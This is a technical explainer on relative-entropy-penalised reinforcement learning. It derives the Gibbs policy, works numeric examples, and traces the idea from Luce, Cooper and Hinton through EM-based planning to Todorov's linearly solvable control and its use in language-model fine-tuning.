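# Relative entropy policy search and reinforcement learning as inference: from Gibbs policies to language-model fine-tuning

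## The relative-entropy penalty and the Gibbs policy it yields

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions from a numerical reward. Many of its methods are based on one rule for improving a decision-maker. The rule multiplies the current probability of each action by the exponential of the reward that the action earns, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Psychologists, control theorists, roboticists and developers of language models have all used some version of it. The rule gives the exact solution to a simple optimisation problem, in which the decision-maker collects reward but is penalised for departing from a reference behaviour. Relative entropy, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, determines the penalty.

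### Policies, rewards and relative entropy

The terms used here come from a standard model of decision-making, which Murphy (2025) describes at length in *Reinforcement Learning*. At each step an agent is in a state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward, and the environment then moves to a new state. A policy, usually written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards, and the expected return is its average over the randomness in both the policy and the environment. Reinforcement learning usually looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The algebra requires only the one-step case, in which a language model answers a single question. The prompt is the state, the complete answer y is the action, and the return is a single reward r(y).

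The entropy of a policy, H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y), measures how widely the policy spreads its choices. It is zero for a policy that always gives the same answer, and it reaches its maximum, log n, when n answers are equally likely. (Logarithms here are natural ones.) Relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares two distributions p and q:

KL(p || q) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) )

The relative entropy KL(p || q) is the average, under p, of the logarithm of the ratio of p's probability to q's. It is never negative, is zero only when p and q are the same, and is infinite when p gives some probability to an answer that has zero probability under q. KL(p || q) and KL(q || p) generally differ.

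### Deriving the Gibbs policy

Fix a reference policy π0, such as the behaviour of a model before training, and a penalty weight β > 0, the price in reward of one unit of relative entropy. The penalised objective is

J(π) = E[r] − β KL(π || π0)

where the average E[r] runs over answers drawn from π. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits the penalty into two familiar parts: −KL(π || π0) equals the entropy of π plus the average, under π, of log π0(y). The objective thus favours policies that spread their choices and that stay with answers the reference already makes likely. If the reference is uniform, log π0(y) is the same for every answer and only the entropy matters.

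To find the best policy, write the objective out as a sum and attach a Lagrange multiplier λ to the requirement that the probabilities add up to one:

L = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π0(y) ) + λ ( 1 − Σ π(y) )

Differentiating with respect to the probability of one particular answer, and setting the result to zero, gives

r(y) − β ( log( π(y) / π0(y) ) + 1 ) − λ = 0

and solving for π(y),

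π(y) = π0(y) exp( r(y)/β ) exp( −(λ + β)/β )

The last factor is the same for every answer, so its only job is to make the probabilities add up to one. Calling its inverse Z gives the Gibbs policy:

π*(y) = π0(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z, with Z = Σ π0(y) exp( r(y)/β )

Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, gives the derivation in this form and completes the proof by adding that the objective is strictly concave, so a stationary point is the unique maximum. The sum Z must also be finite, which it is whenever the reward is bounded above.

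Adding a constant to every reward does not change the policy, because the constant cancels against Z. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. If the reference gives an answer probability zero, so does the policy, whatever the reward, so the rule can only reweight answers the reference could already produce.

The formula comes from statistical physics, where the Gibbs variational principle states that the distribution proportional to exp(−energy/temperature) minimises free energy, which is average energy minus temperature times entropy. Here reward corresponds to negative energy, β to temperature, and −β log Z to the minimum free energy. Papers on language models tend to cite more recent sources. For example, *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) credits the 2010 paper that introduced relative entropy policy search (REPS), a robot-learning method, and two later papers.

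### A worked example

Suppose a model can give three answers to a question, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1 the rule multiplies the three probabilities by 1, 2.718 and 7.389, which gives 0.700, 0.680 and 0.369. These add up to Z = 1.749, and dividing by Z gives the Gibbs policy. At β = 0.5 the multipliers are 1, 7.389 and 54.60, and Z is 5.277.

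| Policy | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 2) | Expected reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.350 | 0 |
| Gibbs, β = 1 | 0.400 | 0.389 | 0.211 | 0.811 | 0.252 |
| Gibbs, β = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.350 | 0.517 | 1.385 | 1.106 |
| Always C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.000 | 2.996 |

At β = 1 the worst answer is still the most likely, by a small margin. The reference policy makes it fourteen times as likely as C, and the reward difference of 2 reduces that ratio by a factor of only 7.389. Halving β squares this factor to about 54.6, which puts C well ahead.

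The always-C policy earns the most reward, so ordinary reinforcement learning would choose it. With the penalty at β = 1, however, it scores 2 − 2.996 = −0.996, which is worse than the unchanged reference policy's 0.350. At β = 0.5 it scores 0.502, which is better than the reference but below the Gibbs policy's 0.832.

The Gibbs policy gives some probability to every answer that has some under the reference, but that probability can be too small to matter in practice. At β = 0.1, the policy in the example gives answer A a probability of about three in a hundred million, so sampling from the model would almost never produce it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes from the formula that the model cannot collapse onto a few answers, but this holds only in the strict sense that none of these probabilities reaches zero.

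### How far any other policy falls short

Training rarely reaches the Gibbs policy exactly, so it helps to know what a near miss costs. The answer is exact and takes two lines. Taking logarithms in the formula for π* and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log( π*(y) / π0(y) ) + β log Z

Put this expression for the reward into J(π). The terms in log π0 cancel, and what remains is

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π || π*)

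Since relative entropy is never negative, no policy can score more than β log Z, and only π* scores that much. The identity therefore proves the optimum a second time, without calculus. It also gives the shortfall of every other policy:

J(π*) − J(π) = β KL(π || π*)

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GIST*, use this argument to prove the result for any policy whose relative entropy from the reference is finite. In the example at β = 1, the best attainable score is log 1.749, or 0.559. The reference scores 0.350, so it falls short by KL(π0 || π*) = 0.209. The always-C policy falls short by −log 0.211, about 1.555.

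Maximising the penalised reward is therefore the same task as fitting π to π*. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) states that this holds within any set of policies: the one with the highest penalised reward is the one with the smallest KL(π || π*). The result therefore applies to neural networks, whose architecture always limits the policies they can represent. The best policy in the set may still differ greatly from π* if the set contains nothing close to it. For a language model, Z is a sum over every possible answer, far too many to enumerate, but β log Z does not depend on π, so an optimiser can increase J(π) without computing Z.

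Fan points out that many common fine-tuning algorithms optimise surrogates that only approximate the penalised objective, so the Gibbs policy is the target of such training and not necessarily its result.

### Reward as likelihood, policy as posterior

The Gibbs formula has the same form as Bayes' rule. In Bayesian inference, one starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis, multiplies it by the likelihood (the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true), and rescales to get the posterior. Here the reference policy is the prior, the Gibbs policy is the posterior, and exp(r/β) takes the place of the likelihood.

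The likelihood is invented, but it is consistent. Murphy defines it by introducing an optimality variable, a yes/no variable whose probability of "yes" is proportional to the exponential of the reward. In the example, the factors 1, 2.718 and 7.389 cannot all be probabilities, since two of them exceed one, but subtracting 2 from every reward turns them into 0.135, 0.368 and 1 without changing the Gibbs policy. If we then draw answers from the reference and keep each with its own probability of "yes", we keep about 24 percent of them, and A, B and C occur among those with frequencies 0.400, 0.389 and 0.211.

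Nobody has observed a "yes". Murphy describes the likelihood as just a non-negative weight, and Fan calls it a "pseudo-likelihood". The choice of β also sets how strongly the supposed evidence counts, which in ordinary inference would follow from a model of how the data arose. The algebra alone is not enough to establish whether the correspondence makes fine-tuning language models a form of Bayesian inference.

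### A penalty and a bound give the same policies

One can instead bound the relative entropy and maximise E[r] subject to KL(π || π0) ≤ ε. The two problems have the same solutions. When ε equals the relative entropy of the Gibbs policy for some β from the reference, that policy is also the best one within the bound. Any other policy within the bound has no higher J and a penalty of at most βε, so its expected reward cannot be higher either.

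Each ε small enough to constrain the policy has its own β. As β falls from infinity towards zero, the relative entropy of the Gibbs policy rises steadily from zero towards −log π0(best), where π0(best) is the reference policy's probability of giving a highest-reward answer. In the example this limit is log 20, or 2.996. A larger ε has no effect, because the policy that always chooses C already satisfies the bound.

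To find β for a given bound, one minimises the dual function

g(β) = βε + β log Z(β)

which Murphy gives for a deep reinforcement-learning algorithm that averages over many states. The slope of g is ε − KL(π* || π0), so at the minimum the Gibbs policy uses up exactly the relative entropy that the bound allows. For ε = 0.5 in the example, β comes out at about 0.74 and the policy at about 0.289, 0.400 and 0.311, between the two Gibbs policies in the table.

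The choice between fixing β and fixing ε still matters in practice. For example, doubling all the rewards makes the policy more extreme if β is fixed but leaves it unchanged if ε is fixed. Dymetman raises a related problem with β when rewards are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. β, the share of correct answers and the relative entropy then determine one another through short formulas. Getting 90 percent of answers right takes a β of about 0.23 if the reference is right 10 percent of the time and about 0.45 if it is right half the time. The same β can therefore have quite different effects in two experiments. Dymetman would rather set the target share directly, which requires first estimating how often the reference is right.

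### The two directions of relative entropy

Fitting a model q to a target p can mean minimising either the reverse KL, KL(q || p), or the forward KL, KL(p || q). If q can match p exactly, both are minimised at q = p. Otherwise, they penalise different errors. Reverse KL averages over what the model produces, so it mainly penalises answers that are common in the model but rare in the target. Forward KL averages over the target, so it penalises the model for giving too little probability to answers the target contains.

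If the target is the Gibbs policy at β = 1 and a model never gives answer C but keeps A and B in the right proportion, the reverse KL is a modest −log 0.789, about 0.237, while the forward KL is infinite. Reverse KL is therefore called mode-seeking, because it can be small for a model that concentrates on only some of the target's peaks, and forward KL is called mode-covering. Maximising the penalised reward is reverse-KL fitting, because the divergence in the shortfall identity is KL(π || π*).

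The reverse KL is unusable for some targets. With right-or-wrong rewards, the Gibbs policy approaches the reference policy restricted to correct answers as β goes to zero. This limit gives wrong answers zero probability, but an ordinary language model gives every answer some probability. The model's reverse KL to the limit is therefore infinite however good it is, as Dymetman shows, though the forward KL remains usable.

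Fan shows that forward fitting to a Gibbs target can use samples from the reference, by weighting each answer by exp(r/β) and then training the model to make the weighted answers likely. Huang and colleagues extend the weights to answers drawn from some other policy. The objection in *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) that forward fitting requires samples from the target, which are intractable to obtain, is therefore too strong for a Gibbs target. However, a few samples may carry most of the weight. At β = 0.5 in the example, answer C turns up once in twenty draws from the reference and accounts for more than half of the total weight.

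Ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, also minimises a forward KL, with the source of the examples as its target. This makes it mode-covering, which describes how the model fits its target and does not settle what it forgets. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on fine-tuning, warns against inferring that a mode-covering method preserves more of what the model knew before. In its illustration, a model's distribution has an old peak and a new one. Forward fitting pulls probability away from the old peak to cover the target, whereas reverse fitting can shift the new peak and leave the old one alone.

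There is also a clash of names. Several papers use "forward" and "reverse" for the penalty itself, with the reference policy in the place of the target. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), for example, reverse KL means KL(π || π0) and forward KL means KL(π0 || π). The penalty in J is "reverse" in this sense too, but turning it round changes the problem and not just the method of fitting. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the optimum for the forward penalty:

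π(y) = β π0(y) / ( λ − r(y) )

Here λ is larger than every reward and is chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. *EMA Policy Gradient* also derives the optimum under this penalty. It contains no exponential, so the exponential rule depends on penalising KL(π || π0) in particular. In the three-answer example at β = 1, λ is about 2.113 and the policy is about 0.331, 0.225 and 0.444. Answer C is more than twice as likely as under the Gibbs policy, while B is less likely than in the reference, despite its above-average reward. On mathematics problems with one small model, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* reports better results from penalising KL(π || π0), and suggests that penalising KL(π0 || π) keeps entropy higher than is useful for such problems.

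### Fixed anchor and trust region

So far the reference has been a fixed anchor, meaning that the same π0 is used throughout training, as the pretrained model is in much fine-tuning of language models. In a trust-region method, the reference is instead the policy from the previous update, and the penalty or bound limits how far a single update can move the policy. Murphy's overview makes the same distinction between "KL control", which holds the prior fixed, and "EM control", which takes it from the previous iteration.

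The same formula applies whether the reference stays fixed or is replaced after each update, but repeated updates give different results. In the three-answer example with β = 1, suppose the first updated policy becomes the reference for a second update with the same rewards. The exponentials multiply, so the second policy gives the answers probabilities of 0.133, 0.350 and 0.517, exactly the Gibbs policy for β = 0.5 with the original reference. After k rounds, the policy equals a single update from the original reference with penalty β/k, and it approaches the always-C policy as k grows. With a fixed reference, it would stay at 0.400, 0.389 and 0.211. A trust region therefore keeps each update small but does not limit the total change. The two updates have relative entropies of 0.252 and 0.280, but the second policy's relative entropy from the original reference is already 1.106.

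Usage varies here too. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) describes the objective with a reference policy π_ref as "the standard trust-region formulation of RL", although the formula does not require the reference to move. There are also intermediate schemes, such as the one in *EMA Policy Gradient*, which uses an exponential moving average as its anchor so that the reference follows the policy with a delay.

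## Reward treated as a probability, 1959–2006

The softmax rule entered the study of choice without any penalty attached. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that people choose each option with a probability proportional to a positive number v, the strength of the option:

P(i) = v(i) / Σ v(j)

Under Luce's rule, the ratio between the probabilities of two options does not depend on which other options are available. Multiplying every strength v by the same constant leaves the probabilities unchanged. Writing v = exp(u) turns the rule into softmax, the Gibbs policy with a uniform reference and β = 1. Adding the same constant to every u then leaves the probabilities unchanged. The methods described below differ in whether they treat reward as v or as u.

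### Softmax as a device for exploration

A program that always takes the action with the highest estimated return never learns whether it has underestimated the others. Softmax choice was a common remedy in early reinforcement learning. Sallans and Hinton used it in *Using Free Energies to Represent Q-values in a Multiagent Reinforcement Learning Task* (2000), choosing actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where Q is the estimated return from an action and T is a temperature. They remarked that this rule gives the best trade-off between expected payoff and the entropy of the choices, which is the result derived above for a uniform reference.

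However, they did not want the entropy for its own sake. They lowered T from 1.0 to 0.01 during training, so the program ended up almost always taking the action with the highest estimate, and they scored the finished policies on reward alone. Their test was a grid game in which two agents try to get past a blocker. A small neural network trained on 400,000 joint actions scored −6738 over 10,000 steps. A lookup table trained on a million actions scored −6904, and random play scored −9986.

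### Utility as the probability of an event

Decision analysts found a different use for probability. A belief network is a graph of uncertain quantities with the probabilities that connect them, and an influence diagram adds decisions and a numerical value to be maximised. In 1988 Cooper, in *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams*, showed how any algorithm for belief networks could also solve influence diagrams. He replaced the value v with a yes/no variable V and rescaled the values to lie between 0 and 1:

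P(V = yes) = (v − v_min) / (v_max − v_min)

In his example, the values of two actions depend on a hidden fact A. Action 1 is worth 4 if A is true and −1 if it is false, while action 2 is worth −3 if A is true and 7 if it is false. The rescaled values are 0.7 and 0.2 for action 1, and 0 and 1 for action 2. Given the available evidence, A has a probability of about 0.62, so V has a probability of 0.51 under action 1 and 0.38 under action 2. Reversing the scaling gives action 1 an expected value of 10 × 0.51 − 3 = 2.1. Because the scaling is linear, rescaling before or after averaging gives the same result, so the action that makes V most likely always has the highest expected value.

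Cooper fixes each decision in turn, computes the probability that V is "yes", and picks the decision that makes it highest. He never computes the probability of each decision given that V is "yes". With equal prior probabilities, that posterior would give action 1 a probability of 0.57, and an agent that sampled its action from it would choose the worse action 43 percent of the time.

### The relative payoff procedure

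Hinton's relative payoff procedure, from 1989, does turn such a posterior into a policy, and then repeats the step. It applies to a neural network in which each connection is a random switch, with its own probability of being closed on each trial. The network runs many trials, each earning a reward of zero or more. The new probability for each switch is the fraction of the total reward that the network earned while that switch was closed.

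This can change the probabilities a great deal in one update. An older rule for the same network makes small changes after every trial. If a trial earns reward R, the rule adds eR(1 − p) to the probability p of each closed switch and subtracts eRp from that of each open one, where e is a small step size. This is a form of REINFORCE, the standard method for following the gradient of expected reward from samples. On average, it moves p by

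e p(1 − p) × (mean reward when closed − mean reward when open)

The relative payoff procedure changes p by the same expression, but with e replaced by 1 divided by the overall mean reward. It therefore takes a gradient step, often a large one. Large gradient steps can overshoot and reduce the reward. In 1989 Hinton knew of no proof that the procedure avoids this, although it had always worked in practice.

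### Why the mean reward cannot fall

In *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1997) proved that, under suitable conditions, the relative payoff procedure cannot lower the mean reward. Their proof maps the procedure onto a form of expectation-maximisation (EM), which Dempster, Laird and Rubin described in 1977 as a way to fit models with hidden variables. The E-step computes the posterior distribution of the hidden variables under the current parameters. The M-step then chooses the parameters that maximise the average joint log-probability of the hidden and observed variables under that posterior. Each round raises the likelihood of the data or leaves it unchanged.

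In the reward version, the hidden variable is the action y, which for Hinton's network means the positions of all the switches. The observation is an imaginary event whose probability is proportional to the reward, and the parameters are those of the policy. Let V(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) be the mean reward, with no reward below zero. The E-step forms a reward-weighted target from the current policy:

q(y) = π_old(y) r(y) / V(π_old)

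For a new policy π that does not rule out any action in the target, this definition lets us write the improvement as an average under q:

V(π) / V(π_old) = Σ q(y) π(y) / π_old(y)

Jensen's inequality states that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Applied here, it gives

log V(π) − log V(π_old) ≥ Σ q(y) log( π(y) / π_old(y) )

The M-step maximizes the right-hand side over π. The right-hand side is zero when π = π_old, so its maximum is at least zero, and V(π) is therefore at least V(π_old). This holds even if π is far from π_old.

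Maximising the right-hand side minimises KL(q || π), so the M-step is a forward-KL fit to the target. For independent switches, the best fit sets each switch's probability to its probability under q, which is Hinton's fraction of the total reward. If every reward is 0 or 1, the target is the current policy restricted to its successes, as in filtered fine-tuning of language models. Robotics researchers later used the same weighting for continuous actions and called it reward-weighted regression.

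The guarantee does not extend to finding the best policy. Suppose two independent switches give a reward of 3 if both are closed, 2 if both are open and 0 otherwise. If each is initially closed with probability 0.3, the mean reward is 1.25. One update lowers both probabilities to 0.216 and raises the mean reward to 1.37. Further updates bring the mean reward close to 2, but the network never learns to close both switches and get 3.

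The proof also assumes exact averages. If a policy chooses between two equally likely actions and is updated after two trials, there is a one-in-four chance that both trials pick the worse action. If that action earns any reward, the procedure gives the better action a probability of zero and can never try it again.

### What happens when a constant is added

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions with rewards of 1 and 3. Each relative payoff update triples the odds of the better action, so its probability goes from 0.5 to 0.75 and then to 0.9. Adding 10 to both rewards changes nothing that matters to the agent, but the odds now grow by a factor of only 13/11 per update. The probability reaches 0.54 after one update and takes 14 updates to pass 0.9.

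| Weight given to each action | Start | After 1 update | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward (1 and 3) | 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.900 | 0.964 |
| Reward plus 10 (11 and 13) | 0.5 | 0.542 | 0.583 | 0.623 |
| Reward minus 1 (0 and 2) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exponential of reward, with any constant added | 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.982 | 0.998 |

Subtracting 1 does the opposite and eliminates the worse action in a single update. Cooper's scaling always gives the worst outcome a probability of zero. This is harmless when the program only compares actions, but it has a drastic effect when the same numbers are used to reweight a policy.

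An exponential weight removes this dependence, since the constant cancels in the Gibbs policy. However, doubling both rewards makes the exponential update more extreme while leaving the relative payoff update unchanged, which is why the exponential rule needs a temperature. In Luce's terms, reward is v in the relative payoff procedure and u in the exponential rule. Since multiplying by r is the same as multiplying by exp(log r), a relative payoff update is a Gibbs update with β = 1 and log r in place of the reward.

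### Planning as inference

Dayan and Hinton's result concerns a single decision followed by a reward. In planning, an agent takes a sequence of actions, each of which affects the states it will face later. Attias (2003), in *Planning by Probabilistic Inference*, treated the actions as hidden variables with prior probabilities and computed their posterior distribution, given that the agent reaches a goal state within a specified number of steps. Existing inference algorithms can then do the planning.

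Toussaint and Storkey (2006), in *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, objected that Attias's method requires the user to fix the total time in advance without a principled way to choose it. They also objected that the most probable action sequence, which Attias proposed as the plan, does not in general maximise expected future reward. One reason is that a fixed sequence cannot adapt if the agent ends up in an unexpected state by chance.

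Their own method aims for an exact match with the usual objective, the discounted return, in which a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The obstacle is that a return is a sum over time steps, whereas the likelihood of a series of observations is usually a product. Toussaint and Storkey got round it by imagining many processes of different lengths, each of which can produce only one reward event, at its last step. They proceed as follows:

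1. Draw a length T with probability (1 − γ)γ^T.
2. Run the policy from the start state until step T.
3. Let a yes/no event R occur with a probability equal to the reward at that step, after scaling rewards to lie between 0 and 1.

Averaging over the random length gives

P(R = yes) = Σ (1 − γ) γ^T E[r_T] = (1 − γ) V(π)

where V(π) is now the expected discounted return. For example, with γ = 0.9, a policy that earns a single reward of 1 at step 3 has a return of 0.9³ = 0.729. The event R occurs only if T happens to be 3, which has a probability of 0.0729. The constant 1 − γ is the same for every policy, so the policy that makes R most likely is also the one with the highest expected return. In a longer report, Toussaint, Harmeling and Storkey (2006), in *Probabilistic inference for solving (PO)MDPs*, compare the random length to the lifespan of an agent that has a probability of 1 − γ of dying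 after each step.

The E-step calculates the probability of each state after t steps in a forward pass, and the probability of the reward event from each state with a given number of steps remaining in a backward pass. Neither calculation depends on the total length, so one pass in each direction is enough for all the imagined processes. Together they give posterior distributions over the states, the actions and the length.

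The exact M-step multiplies the current probability of each action by Q, the expected return from taking that action and then following the current policy, and rescales the results to sum to one. This is the relative payoff rule applied in every state, with Q in place of the reward. Toussaint and Storkey's experiments used a faster version that chooses the action with the highest Q.

### How much inference adds to planning

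Toussaint and colleagues prove that, with exact inference and this greedy M-step, EM makes the same policy updates as policy iteration, a planning algorithm that evaluates a policy and then switches to the best action in each state. EM in general guarantees only a local optimum, but policy iteration reaches the global one, so this version of EM does too. For a small, fully known problem, the inference view therefore yields a familiar algorithm.

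Toussaint and Storkey's maze experiment therefore tested how much computation their method needed more than how good its result was. The maze measured 100 by 100, its walls were traps, and each action had a 0.2 probability of leading to a random transition. They used no discounting (γ = 1) and gave all path lengths equal prior probability. Their program needed far fewer evaluations of the transition probabilities than value iteration or policy iteration. All three methods produced the same policy in the states the agent was at all likely to visit.

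The saving came from knowing the start state. The forward pass shows which states the agent cannot reach in time, and the program skips them. Toussaint and Storkey warned against overstating the result, since one could add a similar forward pass to the older methods.

The posterior distributions contain information that policy iteration does not compute. Toussaint and colleagues also used a smaller maze with three routes to the goal: a short one between two trap walls, one through a narrow doorway, and a long safe one. The posterior over path length had separate peaks for routes of different lengths, and even under a random walk it showed that longer alternatives to the direct route had a real chance of success. Over four updates, the probability of reaching the goal rose from 0.000015 to 0.61.

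The equivalence with policy iteration no longer holds when inference is approximate or the agent cannot see the full state. Toussaint and colleagues tested a simulated robot that could sense only adjacent walls and had a memory with three possible values. In one maze the robot had to turn left, right, right and left at successive junctions, and EM found a way for it to use the memory to track which corridor it was in. They knew of no greedy M-step that worked well for such problems, so they used the exact M-step.

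All these experiments assumed known transition probabilities. In *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning as Mixture Learning*, Vlassis and Toussaint (2009) found the 2006 model impractical when these probabilities are unknown, because a program learning from sampled runs would use only the last reward of each run. They rearranged the mixture so that every reward along a run counts. On a small test problem, their method found the optimal policy in all five repetitions with 50 runs per update, but often settled on a worse one with 10. The paper credits the yes/no reward variable to Cooper and to Dayan and Hinton, among others.

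### Linear and exponential likelihoods

An exponential likelihood would have made the random path length unnecessary. One can attach a yes/no event to every time step and condition on all of them being "yes". The product of the likelihoods then depends on the sum of the rewards, since exp(r₁) × exp(r₂) = exp(r₁ + r₂). Toussaint and colleagues mention exponentiated rewards as a possible way to achieve equivalence, but they chose the mixture, partly because it handles discounting and an open-ended horizon.

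Exponentiated rewards do not give the same equivalence when outcomes are random. Suppose one action always earns 1 and another earns 0 or 1.9 with equal probability. The certain reward has the higher mean, 1 against 0.95, and any increasing linear scaling keeps that order. But the mean of exp(r) is 2.72 for the certain reward and 3.84 for the gamble, so EM with this likelihood moves towards the gamble. If the rewards are first divided by a temperature of 10, the exponential is nearly linear over this range, and its mean is again higher for the certain reward.

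With a likelihood proportional to reward, EM increases the expected return. An exponential likelihood exp(r/β) with a fixed prior π0 leads to a different objective, even when each action has a known reward. The posterior is then the Gibbs policy, which maximises the penalised objective J(π) and so still gives some probability to poor actions.

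## Control problems with a relative-entropy cost, 2005–2012

Control theory deals with the same decisions as reinforcement learning but usually minimises a cost, which is a reward with its sign reversed. In an ordinary control problem, each action has its own cost, such as fuel, and leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. From 2005, several researchers studied problems in which the cost of acting is a relative entropy, which measures how far the controller moves the system from what it would do if left alone. This cost makes the best behaviour much easier to compute, but the mathematics assumes that the controller can change the probabilities of the next states.

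### Choosing the next state directly

Todorov (2006), in *Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Problems*, introduced this cost for systems with separate, countable states, and developed it further in *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (2009). Each problem starts from passive dynamics p(x'|x), the probability that the system moves from state x to state x' without any control. On a map, for example, the passive dynamics might be a random walk. The controller does not pick from a list of actions. It replaces p with a distribution u(x'|x) of its own choice, and each step costs

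q(x) + KL( u(·|x) || p(·|x) )

where q(x) is the cost of being in state x and can be any function. Leaving the system alone costs only q(x). The controller cannot use a transition that has zero probability under p, since the relative entropy would be infinite. This stops it from jumping straight to a distant goal.

Let v(x) be the lowest expected total cost from state x until the system reaches a terminal state. It satisfies

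v(x) = q(x) + min over u of [ KL(u || p) + Σ u(x'|x) v(x') ]

The expression in brackets is the penalised objective J with its sign reversed. The passive dynamics are the reference, −v(x') is the reward and β is 1. Its minimum is therefore minus the logarithm of the normaliser:

v(x) = q(x) − log Σ p(x'|x) exp(−v(x'))

Todorov defines the desirability of a state as z(x) = exp(−v(x)). Taking exponentials of both sides gives a linear equation, and the best controller is a Gibbs policy in every state:

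z(x) = exp(−q(x)) Σ p(x'|x) z(x')

u*(x'|x) = p(x'|x) z(x') / Σ p(y|x) z(y)

At a terminal state, z is exp(−q). There is no longer a search over actions, only one linear equation for each state. Policy iteration solves a linear system of similar size in every round just to evaluate the current policy, so Todorov equates the work of solving his problem with half a step of policy iteration. The equation remains linear for problems with a fixed number of steps or a long-run average cost, but not when future costs are discounted.

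Suppose the system is about to move either to a goal, which costs 0, or into a pit, which costs 2. Under the passive dynamics, each has probability 0.5, and the current state has no cost. The desirability z is 1 at the goal and exp(−2) = 0.135 at the pit, so z at the current state is their average, 0.568. The optimal controller reaches the goal with probability 0.5/0.568 ≈ 0.88. Its expected total cost is 0.566, made up of a control cost of 0.328 and an expected pit cost of 0.238. Leaving the passive dynamics unchanged would have an expected cost of 1, and making the goal certain would cost log 2 ≈ 0.693.

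An earlier state might lead, under the passive dynamics, with equal probability to the state just described or directly into the pit. Its desirability is (0.568 + 0.135)/2 = 0.352, and the controller avoids going directly into the pit with probability 0.81. The same backward calculation solves a problem of any length.

Because making a particular next step more likely adds to the control cost, a state with several routes to the goal has a lower total cost than a state with only one good route of the same length. If any of the likely next steps will do, the controller can leave the passive dynamics unchanged, with no control cost.

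### Todorov's simulations

The largest test used a 2003 map of internet routers, with 190,914 nodes and 609,066 links. Todorov computed the length of the shortest path from every router to one destination. He took a random walk as the passive dynamics and gave every router except the destination the same cost ρ. When ρ is large, the control costs hardly matter, and v divided by ρ approaches the path length. At ρ = 40, all the estimates were too high by less than 1, so rounding down gave every length exactly. The program ran about five times faster than an equally optimised version of dynamic programming, though Todorov had not yet thoroughly compared it with dedicated shortest-path algorithms.

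Numerical precision limits how large ρ can be in practice. The longest of these paths had 15 steps, so the desirability at its start was roughly exp(−600), or 10^−261. At ρ = 70 it would be about 10^−456, which standard computer arithmetic rounds to zero.

In another test, an underpowered car had to park on a hill. Todorov's method reached the same performance as two standard algorithms, with about a tenth as many updates as policy iteration and a hundredth as many as value iteration. Counting updates understates the advantage because it leaves out the time that the standard algorithms spend searching over actions.

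These problems suited the method, but a machine-repair problem is more informative about ordinary control because it had a conventional list of actions and costs. The machine had 100 possible conditions, and at each of 50 steps the operator chose one of ten levels of repair. Todorov constructed a linear problem in which each original action kept its cost and effect. He solved it, then replaced each optimal distribution with the closest available action. The resulting policy cost 0.9 percent more than the best one, while a random policy cost 64 percent more. He had no bound on the error this approximation could cause in other problems. Todorov's lecture slides *Linearly-Solvable Stochastic Optimal Control Problems* (2014) report a similarly close match between the true and approximate costs in a small grid world.

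Todorov also devised a learning version, Z-learning, for cases where p and q are unknown. After observing a move from x to x', it updates its estimate of z with a learning rate α:

z(x) ← (1 − α) z(x) + α exp(−q(x)) z(x')

Z-learning can find the optimal costs from observations of the uncontrolled system alone. On a grid with obstacles, it learned faster than Q-learning, a standard method that must estimate a separate value for every action in every state.

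### Path-integral control

Substituting the linear equation into itself repeatedly gives

z(x) = average over passive runs of exp(−total state cost)

In the two-step example, an uncontrolled run reaches the goal a quarter of the time and the pit three quarters of the time. The average is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.135 = 0.352, as before. One can therefore estimate the cost of the best possible control by running the system many times without control. Todorov warns in his slides that the estimate may converge slowly, because uncontrolled runs may rarely reach the states with low cost.

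Kappen had found the continuous version of this result in 2005, in *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems*, and called the average a path integral, after a similar sum over paths in physics. Todorov credits this work and a 1982 paper by Fleming and Mitter as a basis for his own continuous results, but says his discrete ones had no precursors.

In the continuous problem, the controller applies a force u to a system that random noise also disturbs:

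dx = a(x) dt + B(x) ( u dt + σ dω )

Here a(x) is the drift without control, B(x) determines how forces affect the state, dω is random noise and σ is its strength. The cost per unit of time is q(x) + |u|²/(2σ²). Over a short time h, the force u shifts the distribution of the next state without changing its spread. The relative entropy between the shifted and unshifted distributions is h|u|²/(2σ²), which equals the control cost over that time. A quadratic control cost, the usual choice in engineering, is therefore a relative entropy when its coefficient is 1/(2σ²).

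Todorov's supplementary notes give the general condition. If the noise enters the system through a matrix C and the control cost is ½ uᵀRu, the equation becomes linear when

C Cᵀ = B R⁻¹ Bᵀ

The noise must therefore act only in directions the controller can push, and the penalty on control must be low where the noise is strong and high where it is weak. A real machine may not meet either requirement. A gust of wind can push a vehicle sideways even if its engine cannot, and a precise motor, whose weak noise calls for a high penalty, may be inexpensive to run. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) reviews several derivations of the method and finds the same limitation in all of them.

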